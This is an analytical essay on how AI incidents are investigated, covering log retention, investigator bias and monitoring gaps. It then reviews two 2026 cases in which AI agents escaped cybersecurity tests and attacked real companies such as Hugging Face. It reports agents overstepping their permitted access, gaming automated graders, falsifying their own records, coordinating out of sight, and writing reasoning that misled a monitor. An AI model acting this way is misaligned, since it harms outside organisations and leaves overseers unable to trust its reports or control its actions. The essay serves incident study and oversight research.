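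If Larkfield had kept only its operating and change logs, the investigator could have explained the deletion, but it would have looked like an accident nobody could have predicted. With only the release records, she would have had good reason to suspect the cause but no way to confirm it. If Pell had noticed the missing clients on October 12, the conversation would already have been gone under a 30-day retention limit.

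Incident investigators depend on companies agreeing to share their evidence. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe an invented case in which a financial assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The model's developer links this with high confidence to poisoned training examples. The firm using the assistant can rule out some other explanations from its own logs. The regulator starts with only the harmful outputs and whatever the firm provides, then learns that the developer has already updated the model. The people harmed and the officials who have to judge the case often don't have the best evidence about the cause.

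### Looking only for the risks on the list

A release report could also mislead investigators. If Larkfield lists hacking, privacy leaks and rude answers as Wren's main risks, an investigator may look for those and overlook another cause, such as a slow database.

Experiments on workplace accidents suggest that what investigators read beforehand and the forms they use can distort their conclusions. In *An illusion of objectivity in workplace investigation* (2019), professionals and students investigated a simulated industrial accident. Some had first read that the worker or the equipment had an unsafe history, and this biased their conclusions. Participants who used a common checklist of causes identified the causes less accurately than those who used an open-ended form, and were more inclined to blame the worker. Professionals with the checklist also looked at less evidence. The open-ended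 form didn't remove the bias from the safety history.

This also counts against Ezell and colleagues' framework, since an investigator could easily treat its three groups as a checklist. Ezell and colleagues do suggest letting investigators add causes that aren't on the list.

The best way to limit bias is to control the order in which investigators see evidence. Dror (2025), in *Biased and Biasing*, recommends that fingerprint examiners study and document the mark from the crime scene before they see the suspect's print. Otherwise they may find in the mark what they already expect. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* gives a more general rule, which is to begin with the evidence that is most objective, most relevant and least likely to bias the reader.

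In the Wren case, the investigator would read the September logs first and write down her explanation and any alternatives before opening the release report. Meanwhile, a colleague who has already read the report could make sure nobody deletes anything important. She would find the time-outs from the logs alone, and the discarded runs would then show that Larkfield had seen the same behaviour in April.

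Training may also help. MacLean (2013), in *Investigating Industrial Investigators*, found that teaching people about tunnel vision reduced the bias from prior safety information. Dror is more sceptical and argues that just knowing about a bias doesn't stop it, so using both the training and the fixed order seems safer. All these findings come from outside AI, but the experiments would be fairly easy to repeat with agent logs.

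The objection is also much stronger against a report's conclusions than against raw records. Nobody at Larkfield had listed "widens its search after a time-out" as a risk in the system card, but the behavior appeared in the discarded transcripts.

### What release tests leave uncovered

Some incidents have no counterpart in the release records at all, because tests can't reproduce everything that happens in use. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a March report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), give several reasons. Developers test mostly in controlled settings, models can respond differently to the same input, and real users behave in far more ways than testers can imagine. The report draws on 87 papers and three workshops with more than 250 participants, and it divides monitoring after release into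 six categories. For Wren, they might look like this:

| Category | What Larkfield can test before release | What it can learn only afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether Wren handles typical requests | Whether it gets worse as requests change |
| Operations | Speed under simulated load | How it copes with Pell's real database |
| Human factors | Whether testers understand its answers | Whether Pell's staff stop checking its work |
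| Security | Resistance to known attacks | New attacks |
| Compliance | Whether it meets the rules in force | Whether customers break the terms of use |
| Large-scale impacts | Very little | Small harms spread across thousands of people |

Investigators can still use release evidence as a baseline. Workshop participants asked how to set performance baselines and how far a system can drift from them before someone should step in. If Larkfield knows that Wren resolved 90% of requests correctly in May, it can repeat the test in August and investigate if the rate has dropped to 80%.

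Participants also said that logs are often scattered. In Wren's case, Larkfield, Pell and a cloud provider might each hold some of them. Participants added that monitoring can suffer from the "streetlight effect", in which people search where data is easy to get instead of where the problem is likely to be. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents, so investigators also need access to complaints.

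The NIST report collects experts' views and doesn't measure how common each problem is. Rao and colleagues think researchers may have paid too little attention to human factors, because these made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature.

Large-scale impacts may be the hardest category for investigators, because there may never be an incident to investigate. Suppose Wren offers slightly smaller refunds to customers who write in poor English. Each of 100,000 people loses $5, and none of them knows what anyone else received. Larkfield's release tests didn't compare refunds by writing style, no single conversation looks wrong, and nobody complains. Larkfield or Pell would find the $500,000 loss only by comparing refunds across thousands of conversations, which they couldn't do unless they had kept the logs.

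## Two investigations of 2026 and what their records allowed

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each investigated why their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers during cybersecurity tests. Agents at both companies left their test environments, and some at OpenAI also falsified parts of their own records. Because the break-ins happened during the tests, the test transcripts also served as operating logs, and both companies still had most of the transcripts.

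### Incidents that nobody had noticed

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. This prompted Anthropic to begin searching its own transcripts on July 23 for cases where Claude had reached the internet from a test that should have been sealed off. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs and had found three incidents by July 24, the earliest from April. By publication, Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

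In all three cases, Anthropic had given Claude a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a practice machine and retrieve hidden text. Anthropic told the models they had no internet access, but they did because of a configuration mistake. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with almost the same name as the fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside systems. An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's system, then stopped.

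The first scan missed a fourth incident because the AI agent Anthropic used to search for relevant transcripts overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found the incident in August, while collecting transcripts for an outside review by METR. It dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. A first pass filtered for traces of internet access, such as public web addresses, and selected 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%) for Claude to review. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious. That is reassuring, but finding all four known cases is weak evidence that the search was accurate, since a search that misses half of all incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time.

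None of this would have been possible if Anthropic had deleted its test transcripts after 30 days. But it had held the January transcript for about seven months without noticing what was in it. Anthropic admits it generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts after the fact, except for some high-risk tests that it monitored more closely. It doesn't give the sample's size. A random 1% of the 141,006 runs would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six runs behind the first three incidents.

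### A new diagnosis from the same transcripts

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. The models had written that they were in a simulation, and Anthropic largely took this at face value. By September it had changed its mind and found two forms of misalignment, recklessness and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it carry on. It also conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had written.

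The transcripts of the three incidents had not changed. Much of the new evidence came from re-running the models. Anthropic restarted a model from a chosen point in its transcript, sometimes after editing what the model could see, and counted what it did next.

| Model | What Anthropic changed | What happened in the re-runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Added signs that the internet was real | The model wrote that it might be real in 88% of re-runs, up from 11%, but went ahead about as often as before |
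| Mythos 5 | Added a line stating that the target was on the public internet | It never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22% it looked for a simulated way to do so |
| Research model | Nothing | It backed off within ten actions in 5.5% |
| Research model | Offered a way to end the task without penalty | It always gave up within four turns of losing its original target |
| Opus 4.7 | Nothing | It acted against the real company in about 69% |
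| Opus 4.7 | Added a notice that access was forbidden | It did so in about 23%, nearly always just by reading |

The re-runs suggest that the research model stopped largely by luck, which weakens one of July's more hopeful conclusions. It was the newest of the three models and the only one that stopped by itself, and Anthropic had taken this as a tentative sign that more advanced models behave better. If every stretch of ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would have stopped within 100 actions about 43% of the time. If its decisions were strongly linked, it might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth. Someone reading only the original transcript would have seen the model recognise a real company and stop, but could not have told how likely it was to do so.

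In another experiment, Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the outputs that the model had received during the incident, one at a time, to test how it weighed evidence. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system, but during the incident the model had clearly said so about only three of them, roughly 1% of its actions.

Re-runs have limits as evidence. Most began partway through a transcript, so the model may simply have continued what it was already doing. In the longer ones, another Claude model invented the outside systems' responses. AI graders did most of the counting, and staff couldn't check all of it. Anthropic therefore trusts comparisons between conditions more than any single rate.

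To avoid the first of these problems, Anthropic also built simulated exercises that started from the beginning. In one, the model could succeed only by going outside the permitted targets. Over 150 runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82%, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. This is fairly good evidence that the newer models behave better in this situation. It doesn't show that they would attack a real company a third of the time, because the AI that ran the exercise was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and nobody knows how often such impossible tasks come up in ordinary use. The newer models also did harm only after stating that the environment was fake, which was true in this experiment.

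Anthropic also ran its monitors on the stored transcripts to see which would have raised an alarm. One, which reviews agents' work afterward, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. When Anthropic removed the model's written reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. The model's insistence that everything was simulated had apparently persuaded the monitor too. It could also persuade human investigators, so they should read an agent's actions before its reasoning.

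### What Anthropic's release records had shown

Anthropic's system cards give mixed evidence on whether the behaviour was foreseeable. Anthropic points out that earlier cards had described milder forms of it. Claude Fable 5, for example, had found excuses for price-fixing in a simulated business after calling the practice unethical, and Claude Mythos Preview had searched for users' credentials without permission. But Anthropic admits that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". Anthropic had never tested a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs that it was simulated with signs that it was real.

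On June 25, Anthropic corrected the summary of its card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, changing the description of alignment risk from "low" to "very low" to match a later section. The incident with Mythos 5 occurred in a type of test that Anthropic regularly runs before release. If this run took place before the June release, a transcript of the model attacking real systems already existed when Anthropic made the correction. It is unclear whether Anthropic has since added the incidents to the card.

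The September assessment also describes how Anthropic chose between two versions of Mythos 5 before the release. The first version's training included some tasks that were impossible to complete properly, where it was rewarded only for accepting failure. Anthropic left these tasks out of the second version's training because it had weak evidence that they made the model lazy. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, though within the normal variation between training runs, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic released the second version, and is now reasonably confident that removing the tasks was a mistake.

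The company could test this because it still had a copy of the model from midway through training. When it continued training from that copy with a wider range of alignment exercises, the new model averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. The original choice was defensible on the evidence at the time, but a readiness report should record this kind of trade-off. An outside reader in June could then have asked how much alignment the company had given up for usability.

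### Six days inside OpenAI

The incident at OpenAI was much larger. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems between July 11 and July 13. Hugging Face announced a break-in on July 16. OpenAI detected suspicious activity inside its own systems on July 19 and connected it to the break-in the next day.

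Three outsiders investigated: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They worked on OpenAI's premises for six days in total. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which came out on August 26, describes how the evidence grew from visit to visit:

| Visit | Main records | Result |
|---|---|---|
| July 29 to 31 | About 285 selected transcripts; the full archive of agents' messages arrived late on the last day | The investigators couldn't draw confident conclusions |
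| August 5 and 6 | The same transcripts, with time to study the message archive | They found that most of the attack was probably missing from their transcripts |
| August 15 and 16 | About 1,300 transcripts, most of them chosen by a simple search | They could follow projects from agent to agent, and discovered that agents had falsified some records |

OpenAI had planned only the first visit. It had chosen the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of particular steps in the attack, a reasonable way to find the important ones quickly. But a report based on them alone would have missed the falsified records.

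To check whether the final set was complete, the investigators picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for each author's transcript. They found the exact action for 93 and a likely author for six more. Tracing 99 of the 100 implies that agents in the set wrote about 95% or more of the messages. Other investigators could copy this simple test, which works because the messages came from a separate source. Many transcripts still lacked some of their agent's activity, so METR estimates that the set covers a little over 90% of what the agents did on the main message board.

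Several other obstacles remained:

- The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no time for each action. The investigators estimated the missing times from moments when an agent had happened to see a clock, and checked their method against 20 exact times from OpenAI.
- They couldn't run the main model. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and said its own researchers couldn't use it either.
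- Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so AI agents did most of the reading. One of these AI analysts overlooked a large amount of data, and another made up differences between two sets of transcripts.
- OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, whereas the investigators' private report contained more than 100.

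The AI analysts are perhaps the biggest worry. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR found that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and in one case it did not make clear that an agent had been malicious and deceptive. The investigators did not catch Sol lying, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed if it had. They spot-checked its work where they could, but it produced more than a thousand pages. Using a model from another developer alongside Sol would have been a useful check, because it might have made different mistakes.

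METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where noted. One noted removal concerns how OpenAI trained and used the main model. Readers would need that information to judge whether OpenAI should have expected this behaviour.

### What the outsiders could establish

OpenAI and the investigators agreed in advance on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself contributed.

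The investigators could answer most of these questions fairly well from the transcripts. Agents often wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but very few held back. Most were trying to learn how an automated grader would score their work so that they could cheat it. The investigators searched every transcript for agents that considered alerting a human and found between three and six, none of which did so.

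The test contributed, because many of its tasks were impossible and agents given those tasks looked for other ways to pass. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another.

The two reports differ on the falsified records. METR found altered entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the set. All the alterations were small experiments and easy to spot, though a more skilful one might have gone unnoticed. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. Both could be right if METR's investigators received a different kind of log. But METR didn't see OpenAI's report before publishing its own, and neither document explains the difference.

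The agreed questions also left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, and how OpenAI had responded. OpenAI set the period as June 26 to July 13, which excluded earlier episodes in training and a later compromise of its own systems.

OpenAI's account is therefore the only evidence of who knew. Around May 26, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to the same hacking test, and those on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. On July 5, responders discovered that agents had taken control of an internal service. They shut the service down and made fixes. The hacking tests resumed on July 7, and the agents were back on the internet the next day.

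OpenAI acknowledges that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response, and says the leaders in charge of incident response had not grasped the significance of the agents' messages. It deserves credit for publishing this, the most damaging part of the story. But no outsider has confirmed who received which warning, or why the tests resumed after two days. Even a thorough investigation of the agents' behaviour can reveal very little about the company's, and Senator Blumenthal's complaint that OpenAI may have limited the investigation is strongest on these questions.

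METR thinks the exercise sets "an excellent precedent". OpenAI invited the investigators back twice, provided about $400,000 in computing credits and let them question nine researchers in some depth. Few companies have given outsiders comparable access during a live investigation. As with its Frontier Risk Report, METR stands by its conclusions but discloses that concern for its relations with companies affected some decisions about wording and redactions. It seems reasonable to regard the access as a good precedent but the scope as a poor one for later investigations to copy.

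### A system card published during the incident

The main model behind the attack had no public system card that an investigator could compare with its behaviour. OpenAI describes the model as an internal research prototype that it never meant to release, so the company's release rules didn't require one.

GPT-5.6 Sol did have a system card, dated July 9, 2026, a day after the agents got back onto the internet and two days before they compromised Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) states that Sol could not carry out complete attacks on well-defended targets by itself in cybersecurity testing. Within days, an agent running on Sol had repeated another agent's attack and run code on one of Hugging Face's production servers.

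This doesn't quite prove the card wrong, because the Sol agent copied a method another agent had worked out, and no single Sol agent is known to have carried out the whole attack. But a reader could easily have taken the card to mean that Sol posed little danger to a company like Hugging Face. The tests behind the statement apparently measured what Sol could do alone, whereas in the incident it had hundreds of collaborators and a more persistent model to learn from.

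The card did report that GPT-5.6 was more inclined than its predecessor to go beyond what users wanted, though it still did so rarely. Like Anthropic's cards, it recorded the type of behaviour before anyone outside the company knew how far it could go.

On July 9, OpenAI's staff could not have mentioned the Hugging Face break-in because it had not happened yet. After July 20, OpenAI could have added a dated note to tell readers that Sol had taken part in a real attack while its usual safeguards were off or reduced. It is unclear whether OpenAI ever did.

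### Comparing the records

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What existed | Transcripts with written reasoning, going back to at least January; the models; a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through training | About 1,300 transcripts with written reasoning; more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents |
| What was missing | Routine review of all test transcripts | A time for each action; some lost activity; reliable entries in about 7% of transcripts; a usable copy of the main model |
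| What re-running models added | The research model had probably stopped by luck; Mythos 5 went ahead despite strong signs that its targets were real | For the outsiders, nothing about the main model; OpenAI's later tests found that its production setup greatly reduces such attacks |
| Who examined the causes | So far, mainly Anthropic | Outsiders for the agents' behaviour; OpenAI for training and its own response |
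| New release tests | Three simulated scenarios based on the summer's incidents | A test of whether a model attacks the systems around it |

Anthropic learned more about causes than OpenAI because it could still run the models. OpenAI had good reason to encrypt a model that had just helped attack another company, and encryption at least preserved it. But the investigators then had to infer from the transcripts alone why agents had joined in. Re-running short stretches under supervision in a sealed environment would have helped a lot, and might have shown how many agents would have stopped if told to.

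The weakness of Anthropic's assessment is that Anthropic wrote it. The company published the full Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can check part of the analysis, but they can't repeat most of the experiments. METR's separate investigation could fill this gap. Anthropic said in July that it was discussing a review in which METR could run the relevant models as well as read all the transcripts. Under the agreement Anthropic announced in September, METR can also examine transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and staff may share confidential information with it. The agreement was initially for eight weeks with an option to extend, so without an extension it would have ended around early November. METR does not appear to have published its findings yet.

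Both companies changed their pre-release tests. Anthropic made its impossible hacking exercise a standard part of testing, along with tasks that tempt a model to leave its sandbox and a simplified copy of the Hugging Face attack. None of its production models carried out that attack. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained on tasks that reward cheating carried it out in 38% of runs, so the test can at least detect a model with this problem. OpenAI added the test in which GPT-5.6 Sol often attacked the surrounding systems and Astra never did.

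OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. That may be true, but OpenAI improved the monitoring after learning what the attack looked like, and the next incident may look different.

Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm that every exercise has a solution, and to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims that may be false. The January incident shows that a test also needs a working way for the model to end it. The early version of Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its own task impossible and tried to give up eight times, but a faulty setting kept the exercise running, and the model then broke into a real system.

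Changes to reporting are less definite. Anthropic plans to regularly publish what it learns about its models' behaviour, beyond what appears in system cards, with clear criteria for what it reports and when. OpenAI will extend its alignment tests to models it uses internally and never releases, which would include a model like the one behind most of the attack. Its plan doesn't include a commitment to publish the results.
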